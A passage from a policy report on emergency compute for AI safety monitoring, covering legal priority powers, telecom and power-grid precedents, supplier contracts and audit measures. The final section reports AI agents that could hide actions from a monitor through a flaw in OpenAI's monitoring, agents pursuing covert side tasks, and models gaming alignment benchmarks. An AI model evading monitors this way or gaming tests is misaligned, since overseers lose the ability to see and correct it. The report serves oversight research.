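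A rated order for cloud compute under the Defense Production Act looks legally possible, but none for an AI incident appears to be public. The Act covers services and facilities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the regulation that carries it out, allows its use for emergency preparedness as well as weapons. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or banks could qualify. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the president could use the Act to buy AI chips for a public cloud. Renting time on a working cluster would go further, since the supplier might have to remove a current customer rather than redirect its next delivery.

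An AI provider couldn't place such an order on its own authority. It would need an agency to place the order, or permission from Commerce, which can also authorise owners and operators of critical infrastructure to place them. This would be difficult to arrange in the first hours of an incident unless the provider had applied in advance.

A rating also needs a buyer and a supplier, so if Google took its own chips away from monitoring, there would be no purchase order to rate. The allocation power might help there, because the regulation lets the government issue a "set-aside", which makes a company reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders. This is close to a protected minimum, except that the government decides what the capacity is for. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports using the Act in AI policy but suggests that the allocation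 power might be better kept for emergencies.

### Priority on the telephone network

Telephone priority has faced many more emergencies than any compute reserve. The US has three main programmes, which the FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022) describes. (The FCC regulates American communications.)

| Programme | What gets priority | Legal basis | Size in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
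| Telecommunications Service Priority | Installing and repairing lines | Mandatory rules | About 365,000 circuits |
| Wireless Priority Service | Mobile calls | Rules for companies that choose to join | Over 606,000 users |
| Government Emergency Telecommunications Service | Calls on the public telephone network | Contracts only | Over 330,600 card holders |

Wireless Priority Service ranks its users in five levels, from national leaders down to disaster recovery workers. When a user dials \*272 before a number, the call moves up the queue for the next free channel. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the service does not cut off calls in progress. It reports that 95% of priority calls succeed, compared with 92% after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and 99% of more than 3,200 calls during Hurricane Matthew. Without the success rate for ordinary callers in the same hours, we can't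 tell how much priority raised these rates.

The FCC also considered dropping its rules and relying on contracts alone, as most industry commenters preferred. In 2022 it kept the rules, partly because they protect companies from liability for prioritising one user over another, and companies might leave the programmes without that protection. A supplier of compute that pauses a customer's work for someone else's emergency would want the same protection. The FCC allowed companies to pre-empt lower-priority traffic, except for 911 calls, but did not require them to.

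The comparison between telephone priority and compute priority is limited by scale. One call uses a tiny part of a network, so a few thousand priority calls hardly inconvenience anyone. But the 30-day search described earlier would take 60% of a provider's fleet for a day, which would disrupt many other customers' work.

### Verizon and the fire department

In June 2018 a command vehicle from the Santa Clara County fire department was helping at the Pawnee Fire in California when Verizon slowed its internet connection. Firefighters used the vehicle to track crews, engines and aircraft from across the country, which took 5 to 10 gigabytes of data a day. Its plan was called unlimited, but Verizon cut the speed after 25 gigabytes in a billing period, an amount the vehicle could use in three to five days.

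The *Addendum to Brief for Government Petitioners*, filed in federal court that August, contains the e-mails. Verizon offered an upgrade for $2 more a month. A deputy fire chief withheld approval and asked why Verizon was slowing emergency traffic at all. Verizon wrote in July that all its unlimited plans had some kind of speed limit, so the upgrade probably wouldn't have solved the problem. The two sides were still discussing plans when the next fire started.

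On Sunday 29 July the vehicle was at the Mendocino Complex Fire, which became the largest in the state's history to that point, and the vehicle's connection was slow again. Its device downloaded at 0.2 megabits a second, while a crew member's phone downloaded at 20. At 9:38 that evening the department told Verizon to remove the limit immediately. At 1:50 the next afternoon, Verizon's account manager suggested a different plan, at $99.99 for the first 20 gigabytes and $8 for each additional gigabyte. At the vehicle's usual rate of data use, 30 days of firefighting would have cost between about $1,140 and $2,340 on that plan.

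The fire chief, Anthony Bowden, stated under penalty of perjury in the *Addendum to Brief for Government Petitioners* (2018) that Verizon restored the speed only after the department moved to a more expensive plan. Until then, staff used their own devices and other agencies' connections.

Verizon (2018) replied that its practice was to lift speed limits for emergency workers, whatever their plan, and that it had failed to do so because of a "customer support mistake". The court case was about net neutrality, the rule against internet companies favouring some traffic, but Verizon denied that the mistake had any connection with it. A few days later, Maiorana apologised on the company's behalf in *Verizon statement on California wildfires and Hurricane Lane in Hawaii*, said it had lifted the limits for first responders on the west coast and in Hawaii, and promised a new plan with priority access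 at no extra cost.

The court ruled in October 2019 that the FCC had not properly considered public safety when it repealed the net neutrality rules. The judges called the harm from slowing traffic in a public safety emergency "irreparable", according to the law firm Orrick (2019).

California's governor signed a law on this the same month (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1699*, 2019). A fire department or other first responder can now send its mobile internet company the account and line numbers it is using in an emergency. The company must then not degrade that traffic until the emergency ends or the agency stops using the account for it (FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*). An earlier draft required the state's emergency office to send the notice. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1699* (2019) warned that this could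 leave out local emergencies, such as a shooting, that the state office does not coordinate. The industry's trade association opposed the bill, saying it could undermine public safety access.

A similar law for AI could let a hospital or a company investigating a break-in notify its provider, which would then have to lift the usage limits on the named accounts. This would cost the provider little, since a few investigators use little compute. It would also let the people handling the emergency make the decision, which matters because Verizon already had a good policy, but the person answering the e-mails didn't apply it.

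The California law doesn't guarantee capacity, though. It allows "reasonable network management", so a company can still slow traffic when its network is overloaded. Verizon had slowed the vehicle's connection because of its data plan, not because the network lacked capacity. In a real chip shortage, lifting a usage limit might only move the investigator into a longer queue.

### Proposals from 2026

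Several American organisations called for public or emergency compute in 2026, mostly for the government's own use. In May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked congressional leaders for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and staff under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US stores against supply disruptions, and cited reporting that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because its models could run on the machines.

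The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a policy group, proposed a military Strategic Compute Reserve in August. It reports that during the first 38 days of the US operation Epic Fury, classified computing work grew by 89% from one month to the next, while tokens processed in a day rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times the earlier level. A reserve sized for the monthly growth would have fallen far short on the busiest day, and a reserve for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

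*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) lists classified compute among the obstacles to the government's adoption of AI. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats "continuity of compute" as a national security question because agencies, hospitals and banks increasingly rely on AI agents. An outage at a data centre could interrupt all of them.

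None of these proposals would create a reserve to keep a private company's monitoring running. A government reserve could still help in a major incident, for example by running models that look for weaknesses in public networks while the provider searches its own records. The Energy Department's national laboratories are the best existing candidates. Los Alamos has already run OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. The laboratories have secure buildings and experienced staff, but their machines are already used for other work, and someone would have to decide in advance when an AI incident could interrupt it.

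### Objections and replies

Governments can use emergency powers for other purposes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes how the Trump administration laid the groundwork in 2026 for wider use of the Defense Production Act in energy, including for natural gas and coal. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), approved in August, explains how the department will manage its priority ratings in ordinary times as well as emergencies. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow sees an unresolved tension between Congress and the executive over who manages and oversees the Act. An administration could use such powers to favour a friendly AI company or punish a critical one.

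Priority orders could also take compute away from safety work. If the Defense Department places a rated order with a supplier that also runs a provider's monitoring, the supplier may have to interrupt the monitoring because it is unrated work. The law could forbid any priority order from displacing live checks for dangerous use, following the model of the FCC's exemption for 911 calls. To limit political misuse, it could also make each order expire after a few days unless an independent body renewed it, and require the government to publish its reasons afterwards.

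Displaced customers also have a fair complaint. A scientist whose experiment stops may lose a few hours, but stopping a hospital's software on the same machines could do much more harm. The supplier shouldn't have to choose between them during the emergency. If the reserve consists of chips that the supplier rents out at a discount and can reclaim on two minutes' notice, like the interruptible capacity described earlier, the customers who lose their machines have agreed to the risk and paid less for it.

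AI companies guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model. A provider may therefore refuse to copy its weights to a public machine or a competitor's data centre. Venado is evidence that a company will sometimes agree to this when the security is good enough. A provider could also use a less valuable model for the first pass and keep its best one on its own machines.

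Customers' conversations are harder to move, because if a provider sent a month of them to a government computer, many people would reasonably see it as mass surveillance, whatever the purpose. For searches of private records, the government should therefore pay for extra capacity in the provider's own data centres instead of lending its machines. A public reserve would be more useful for work on public networks, or for victims who want help with their own records.

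Chips also become outdated, unlike oil in a cavern, so a reserve full of five-year-old chips may not run the newest models well. Older chips can still be useful, as the rising rents for six-year-old A100s in 2026 suggest, and reading old records needs less advanced hardware than training does. But idle chips are expensive at any age. If a chip costs $4 an hour to keep and the reserve needs it for ten days a year, each hour of emergency use costs $146. The Council's plan avoids most of both problems by adding 20% to the machines that agencies use every day and replace on their normal schedule.

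## Whether reserved capacity arrives when every buyer is short

A reserve protects a buyer only if the supplier hands over the chips. On an ordinary day, the supplier has little reason to refuse. In a common shortage, which hits most buyers and suppliers at the same time, many customers call for their reserved chips, and other companies would pay more for those chips. Supporters and critics of private contracts disagree most about what suppliers would do then.

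The supporters' best argument is that suppliers want to keep their large customers. CNA reports that Anthropic plans to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over seven to ten years. Neither supplier would put that at risk for a few weeks of higher rents. News reports on the 2026 shortage describe late data centres and usage limits, such as Google's limits on Meta, but don't mention any supplier taking running chips from a customer who had reserved them. Companies often settle such disputes privately, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence.

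Critics answer that a customer can't punish a supplier by leaving if every other supplier is full. A hospital or a small social network also has none of Anthropic's bargaining power.

### Why promises fail together

A supplier of capacity options has a reason to sell the same machines more than once, because customers rarely need them on the same day. In the earlier mutual-aid example, ten companies each had a 5% chance of needing 1,000 chips on any day, and a shared pool of 3,000 fell short on about one day in 1,000. A supplier could use the same calculation to justify selling options on 10,000 chips while keeping only 3,000 ready.

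That calculation assumes unrelated incidents. Suppose instead that on one day in 100 a shared problem, such as a newly discovered flaw in software they all use, hits all ten companies, and each then has a 50% chance of needing its chips. On other days the chance is about 4.5%, so each company's average need is the same as before. The pool now falls short on about nine days in 1,000. On days when the shared problem hits, it falls short about five times out of six.

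Backups can also fail together, because two suppliers may use the same make of chip and the same power grid, and they often wait for the same scarce input. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), the main obstacle to more compute was data centres in 2025, chip production in early 2026 and financing by mid-2026. Power was still a problem in October, when Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses, partly because it lacked the electricity to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*.

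Many smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, also share a dependence on Nvidia, whose chips they rent out. Nvidia guarantees some of them a minimum income and takes a share of what they earn above it. *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia told some of these companies they could rent only to customers it approved. If so, a safety team with backup capacity at two neoclouds might need Nvidia's permission to use either.

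Anthropic has reduced some of this risk. Its software can spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This helps if one supplier fails or one type of chip runs short, but it helps less if the whole industry is short of power.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a supplier has promised a provider 1,000 chips at $2.75 per chip-hour, and the provider asks to use them for a week. The provider would pay $462,000 for 168,000 chip-hours. If the market rent has risen to $4.08, the supplier could rent the same chips to someone else for about $685,000.

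If the only consequence is that the provider doesn't pay for chips it didn't get, the supplier gains about $223,000 by breaking its promise. If it also has to pay the provider 10% of the contract price, it still gains about $177,000. It loses money only if the penalty is more than $1.33 per chip-hour, or about 48% of the contract price.

A fixed penalty can be large enough to hold a supplier to its promise in a mild shortage but too small in a severe one. The table shows what the supplier gains or loses per chip-hour by breaking its promise. The first three rents are Blackwell prices from early 2026, and the last is invented.

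| Market rent | Provider just stops paying | Fixed penalty of $1.50 | Penalty of 120% of the price rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.75 | $0 | −$1.50 | $0 |
| $4.08 | +$1.33 | −$0.17 | −$0.27 |
| $4.95 | +$2.20 | +$0.70 | −$0.44 |
| $8.00 | +$5.25 | +$3.75 | −$1.05 |

With the penalty in the last column, the supplier never profits from breaking its promise, however high the rent goes. The penalty only has to exceed what the supplier can gain elsewhere, even though the harm from a missing chip could be far greater. A penalty set this way is also easier to defend in court, since American courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss.

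The example leaves out the supplier's reputation, which matters most when the customer is large and the shortage will soon end. It also leaves out the case where the supplier wants to use the chips itself and may value them above the market rent.

### What SpaceX promised Anthropic

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and also develops its own Grok models. Its May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), disclosed that either company could end their agreements on 90 days' notice. Later that month Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Other buyers would be short of compute at the same time.

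SpaceX made a related argument to the US securities regulator on 1 June, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, but the explanation would worry a customer.

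The companies have since changed the terms, mostly in Anthropic's favour.

| Source of the terms | Monthly payment at full delivery | When either side may first give notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX prospectus, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | No waiting period mentioned |
| SpaceX final prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic filing, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

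Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November kept the October terms, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The filing gives months rather than exact dates, so the earliest the agreements could end is sometime between April and the end of June 2027. As of 17 November, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice.

Ninety days' notice is plenty of time to finish a week-long investigation but too little to replace the chips, since Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic had nothing else on order, Anthropic could be short of compute for nine to 15 months unless it found machines that were already running. Its live monitoring would have to compete with other work for the remaining compute.

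A supplier that competes with its customer can end a contract both to get the chips and to leave its rival with fewer. It can also guess that something has gone wrong if the customer calls for several hundred emergency chips in the middle of the night. A customer that fears revealing this may wait too long before calling.

Anthropic has the same problem with its other large suppliers. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop rival models and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. But its contracts with them are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it. That makes a sudden exit much harder, although such contracts can still allow late delivery.

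SpaceX also has good reasons to keep Anthropic. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. By late November, Musk was sidelining some of SpaceX's own AI projects while the company made more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). When rumours spread that Anthropic might leave in 2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026).

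The danger therefore seems smaller now than in May. But Musk has told his customer what might change his mind, and from January the contract will again let him act if he does change it.

### Late chips and accepted excuses

A service credit is a reduction in the customer's bill when a supplier fails to meet its commitment. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes a similar remedy in Google's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX. If SpaceX missed the delivery deadline of 30 September 2026, it had one more month to deliver. After that, Google could leave the agreement or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee.

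If a fifth of the chips had been missing, Google's monthly payment of $920 million would have fallen by $184 million. That reduction is fair to Google's shareholders, but it doesn't replace the chips needed to run monitoring. It is also the weak penalty in the second column of the earlier table. A right to end the contract isn't worth much either when no other supplier has chips.

A force majeure clause excuses a supplier when an event beyond its control prevents delivery. Some of these excuses are reasonable, such as a fire that destroys the data centre. But if the clause counts a general shortage of chips or electricity as such an event, it excuses the supplier during the kind of shortage the buyer reserved capacity for.

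Government orders are harder to guard against in a contract. In November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its export rules, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Suppliers then told customers in those countries that they could no longer ship their orders. A cloud company waiting for those servers would have a good excuse for leaving its own customers without chips.

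The same event made chips easier to find elsewhere, because owners began selling machines they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. A contract could therefore excuse a supplier from using one site but still require it to offer any equivalent chips it has at another.

### What happens if the supplier goes bankrupt

Many neoclouds have borrowed heavily. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* reports that Credit Benchmark, a financial data company, puts their chance of defaulting within a year at 4.8%. A lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives* points out that neoclouds sign 15-year leases for data centres, while their customers sign for three years at most and sometimes for an hour.

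Larger AI companies are exposed too. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Kulp that a failing neocloud's machines would probably be sold and repriced. Customers only rent the machines, so the new price could be a problem for them.

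Under Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company, a supplier can ask the court to let it keep or reject a contract. If it rejects a reservation, the customer can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever money is left with other unsecured creditors. A customer owed $10 million might get $2 million, perhaps years later.

A bankrupt supplier, like a solvent one tempted to break its promises, has the most reason to reject the reservations that are most valuable to its customers. If it promised chips at $2.75 and can now rent them for $4.08, rejecting the contract raises money for its lenders. In a glut, when the customer needs the reservation least, the supplier would rather keep the contract because the customer is paying more than the market rent.

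A second supplier helps less than it seems. If two neoclouds each have a 4.8% chance of failing in a year and their failures are unrelated, both fail in about one year in 430. But suppose one year in ten is bad, and each company has a 30% chance of failing in a bad year and a 2% chance in any other year. The average is still 4.8%, but both fail in about one year in 107. The second assumption is closer to the truth if both companies depend on the same lenders or on Nvidia's guarantees.

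Many neoclouds would fail in a glut, when replacement chips should be cheap. It would be worse for customers if a company collapsed under its debts while chips were still scarce. An executive at GDT, which sells technology services to businesses, told Kulp in November 2026 that customers shouldn't assume they could find capacity elsewhere. He suggested running the most important work with two suppliers at once. This is expensive, but it might be affordable for live monitoring with the newest classifiers, which use little compute.

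### Paying power stations to be ready

Electricity companies have much more experience with shortages that affect every buyer at once. A cold spell raises demand for heating across a region and can also shut down power stations. Some grids prepare for this with a capacity market, which pays owners to have their plants available, on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC. It penalises plants that fail to deliver in an emergency, as the federal energy regulator, FERC, explains in its *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023). When PJM declares an emergency, it compares each plant's output with the output it expected. If a plant should deliver 100 megawatts and delivers 40, the owner pays a charge on the missing 60. PJM gives the money to plants that delivered more than expected.

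PJM excuses a plant for delivering less power than required only if PJM had approved the plant's planned outage or maintenance in advance, or had sound operating reasons for not scheduling it to run at that level. Frozen equipment and missing fuel don't count. These rules are much stricter than a typical force majeure clause.

### Texas in February 2021

Texas had no capacity market. Its plants earned money by selling electricity and short-term reserves, and the price could rise to $9,000 a megawatt-hour in a shortage. Owners whose plants kept running could make a great deal of money, so they had a strong reason to prepare.

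Many plants failed anyway. The official investigation, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states that shut down, lost output or failed to start. (NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid.) For more than two days, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had an average of 34,000 megawatts unavailable, nearly half its record winter demand.

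ERCOT cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and at one point its operators had nine minutes to avoid a possible complete blackout. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the power cuts.

Frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures across the region and fuel problems caused 31%. Of the units that froze, 81% did so at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand. FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after earlier failures, but some units still had no plan for cold weather.

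Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, and pipelines declared force majeure. Many power stations were selling electricity to people who depended on it, but had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that didn't guarantee delivery. A compute supplier could make the same mistake if the chips it reserves for a customer are in a data centre whose electricity contract lets the utility cut it off in an emergency.

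ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 megawatts from other grids. MISO, which runs the grid in part of the affected area and much of the Midwest, brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east, where the weather was milder. MISO and another neighbouring grid, SPP, also cut off some customers, but their largest cuts totalled 3,418 megawatts of demand, compared with ERCOT's 20,000.

### The PJM grid in December 2022

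The biggest test of PJM's penalties was Winter Storm Elliott, on 23 and 24 December 2022. The grid lost more than 40,000 megawatts of generation, and gas-fired plants accounted for 70% of the outages, according to PJM figures in PA Environment Daily (2023). PJM took emergency measures but avoided rolling blackouts.

PJM charged the owners about $1.8 billion. They filed 15 complaints, arguing among other things that PJM had forecast demand badly, declared the emergency improperly and penalised plants it hadn't asked to run. After eight meetings with a judge, 81 parties agreed to cut the penalties by 31.7%. FERC approved the settlement in December 2023, almost a year after the storm. PJM (2024) puts the reduced total at about $1.25 billion, which owners could pay over three or nine months.

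Because penalties fund the bonuses, the settlement also reduced payments to owners whose plants had worked. Constellation and Vistra, which were due large bonuses, had opposed the settlement talks. If owners expect PJM to reduce penalties after the next storm too, they have less reason to spend money preparing for it. In July 2023, FERC had also let PJM narrow the definition of an emergency, so penalties now apply in fewer situations.

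The penalties didn't make the plants reliable. More plants might have failed without them, but a comparison with Texas can't settle this, because the storms and the grids were different. The two storms show that a large payment for running, or a large charge for not running, can't thaw a frozen plant, so the owner has to prepare before the storm.

### Terms worth copying

The Texas plants froze in weather they were supposed to withstand, which is a strong argument for testing reserved capacity. The earlier draft clause includes unannounced drills, but a drill with one customer can't detect overselling. If a supplier promises 460 chips to each of five providers and keeps only 600 ready, it passes every separate drill even though it is 1,700 short of the 2,300 it promised. An outside auditor should sometimes have all five providers request their chips in the same hour.

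The penalty should rise with the market rent, as in the last column of the earlier table. The contract should also name the price index and define when a call is valid, so that the supplier can't dispute it for a year. The list of excuses should be as short as PJM's, with an exception for events that neither company can prevent, such as government orders.

Separate locations helped MISO because its neighbours had better weather. A provider needs backups that differ in whatever is likely to fail, which may mean a different power grid or type of chip as well as a different company. The provider should also check whether the supplier's own contracts for power and data centres are as firm as the supplier's promise to it.

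Collateral is money that the supplier deposits in advance and loses if it doesn't deliver. Without it, a penalty on a bankrupt supplier may be worth little. The PJM settlement dealt with non-payment by making any owner that defaulted owe its original, higher penalty, but a company with no money couldn't pay that either. In the draft clause, the supplier reserves 460 chips. If rents rose to $8 and it delivered none of them for a week, a penalty of 120% of the price rise would be about $490,000, which the supplier could deposit in cash or cover with a bank guarantee.

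A supplier will charge a higher fee for accepting larger penalties and posting collateral, and a small neocloud may not be able to offer these terms at all. If the supplier fails, the buyer gets money rather than chips. But the terms make failure less likely, and the buyer could use the money to rent chips elsewhere if any were available.

### How chips differ from power stations

Most plants that failed in the two storms were physically unable to run. In a chip shortage caused by high demand, the machines usually work, and the supplier has to decide who gets them. A penalty can change that decision, so penalties tied to scarcity may work better for chips already in use than they did for frozen plants. Chips in an unfinished data centre are more like the frozen plants, so a separate backup is worth more than a larger penalty.

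Compute is also easier to move than electricity in some ways. A provider can search old records in another region if privacy rules and its security standards allow it, whereas Texas could import only what its few connections to other grids could carry. Some of the work can also wait until the evening, while a grid has to match supply and demand every second.

In other ways, chips are harder to replace than electricity. A megawatt-hour from one plant works as well as one from another, but a provider may have to adapt its software before it can use a different type of chip. PJM can also monitor the plants on its grid, declare an emergency and order them to run. Nobody has that role for compute, so each customer has to enforce its own contract while the supplier decides whom to serve first.

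Chip shortages also last much longer than storms. Chip rents rose for most of 2026, and in early December the main rental indices were still fairly stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026). A power plant owner has to get through a few bad days, while a compute supplier may have to turn down higher offers every day for months. A 90-day exit clause lets the supplier stop before the shortage is over.

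## Whether outsiders can check that safety work is still running

A contract or a law can protect monitoring only if someone notices when a provider cuts it. Monitoring can't be metered the way a grid operator meters the output of every power station, and the easiest figures to report (money, chips and staff) can stay level while protection falls.

### How protection can fall on a level budget

Suppose a provider runs its monitor on 1,000 chips. In January the monitor reads all the traffic and finds 90 of the 100 harmful acts each day. By June traffic and harmful acts have both doubled, but the monitor still has only 1,000 chips. The provider can check a random half of the traffic, switch to a smaller monitor that needs half the compute and catches 70% of harmful acts, or let a queue of unchecked traffic build up.

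| | Traffic checked | Harmful acts found each day | Wait after ten days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | All | 90 of 100 | None |
| June, random half | Half | 90 of 200 | None |
| June, smaller monitor | All | 140 of 200 | None |
| June, queue | All, eventually | 90, while the backlog grows | Ten days |

The chip count is the same in every row. On these numbers the smaller monitor is the best June option, so a rule against replacing monitors with ones that need less computing power would be a mistake. But an outsider who knew only that the provider checks all its traffic would think nothing had changed since January.

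A monitor can also become less effective without any change to it. METR (2026) had one model review an agent's actions and flag signs that the agent was pursuing a second task besides the assigned one. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. A provider that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor could therefore lose protection even if it doesn't reduce the computing power used for monitoring.

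Staff numbers have a similar weakness. A team of 40 investigators stays the same size if its five most experienced members move to a product launch and five recruits replace them. A provider can also keep its safety budget steady by changing what it counts as safety work, so it matters that Anthropic itself classified the work behind its 6% figure.

### Four better measures

The **share of activity checked** shows whether the monitor has begun sampling a smaller fraction of what the models do. To calculate it, an auditor needs separate systems to count how much the models did and how much of that the monitor read. Providers already count the tokens they bill to customers, so an auditor could compare tokens billed with tokens scanned.

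Agents that work inside the company produce no bills, and the count of their actions may be wrong. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A log that omits the actions the monitor misses will still show 100% coverage. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

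A provider can measure the time from alert to review using only timestamps, so it can share the figure without showing anyone a conversation. But an average can hide long waits. If a provider reviews 900 alerts within an hour and another 100 after 20 days, the median wait is under an hour. Unreviewed alerts have no review time, so the provider should also report how many are open and how old the oldest is.

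A provider can shorten the wait for review by flagging less or by closing alerts without reading them properly. To catch the second, an auditor has to reopen a random sample of closed cases and judge them again, which requires access to the conversations.

**Detection of planted test cases.** An auditor slips harmful-looking requests or agent actions into ordinary traffic and counts how many the provider catches. This is the only one of the four measures that directly tests how good the monitor is. A precise estimate requires many cases. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate could easily be from 83% to 94%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

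The provider could train its monitor on old test cases or learn to recognise the auditor's accounts. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a similar problem with tests of the models themselves in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), where she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. The auditor therefore needs fresh cases, accounts that look ordinary and enough knowledge of the monitor to write difficult tests.

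METR has done something close to this at Anthropic. In March 2026 it described an exercise in which it looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic received a 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. An exercise like this finds weaknesses, but it can't show whether protection fell from one month to the next. To show that, the auditor would have to repeat tests of equal difficulty, including during a shortage.

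An unannounced surge drill shows whether the extra chips and people arrive, and the earlier draft clause already requires two a year. An outsider can make each drill a harder test by running a harmless imitation of an attack from ordinary customer accounts a few weeks beforehand. During the drill, the outsider records how long the chips take to arrive, how long the team spends searching for traces of the imitation attack, and how many of those traces it finds.

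A provider could pass a drill by borrowing chips from live monitoring, so the outsider should also measure how much traffic the monitor checks during the drill. If the reserve would be missing on one day in ten, two drills on random days have only a 19% chance of hitting such a day. The outsider should therefore pick days when customers are queuing for chips, and as few managers as possible should know the date. Somebody outside the company needs the authority to start the drill, which would have to come from a contract or a law. No AI provider appears to have published the results of such a drill.

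### What evaluators can see now

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six have company computers and office space. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

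Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team can't pass what it learns to other METR researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team fewer people to consult.

METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The lack of customer data is a serious gap when checking misuse monitoring, because most of the evidence is in customers' conversations. METR could still ask for counts and waiting times and plant its own test cases, but it probably couldn't reopen real cases to see whether Anthropic had judged them correctly.

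Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

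| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; it can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
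| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

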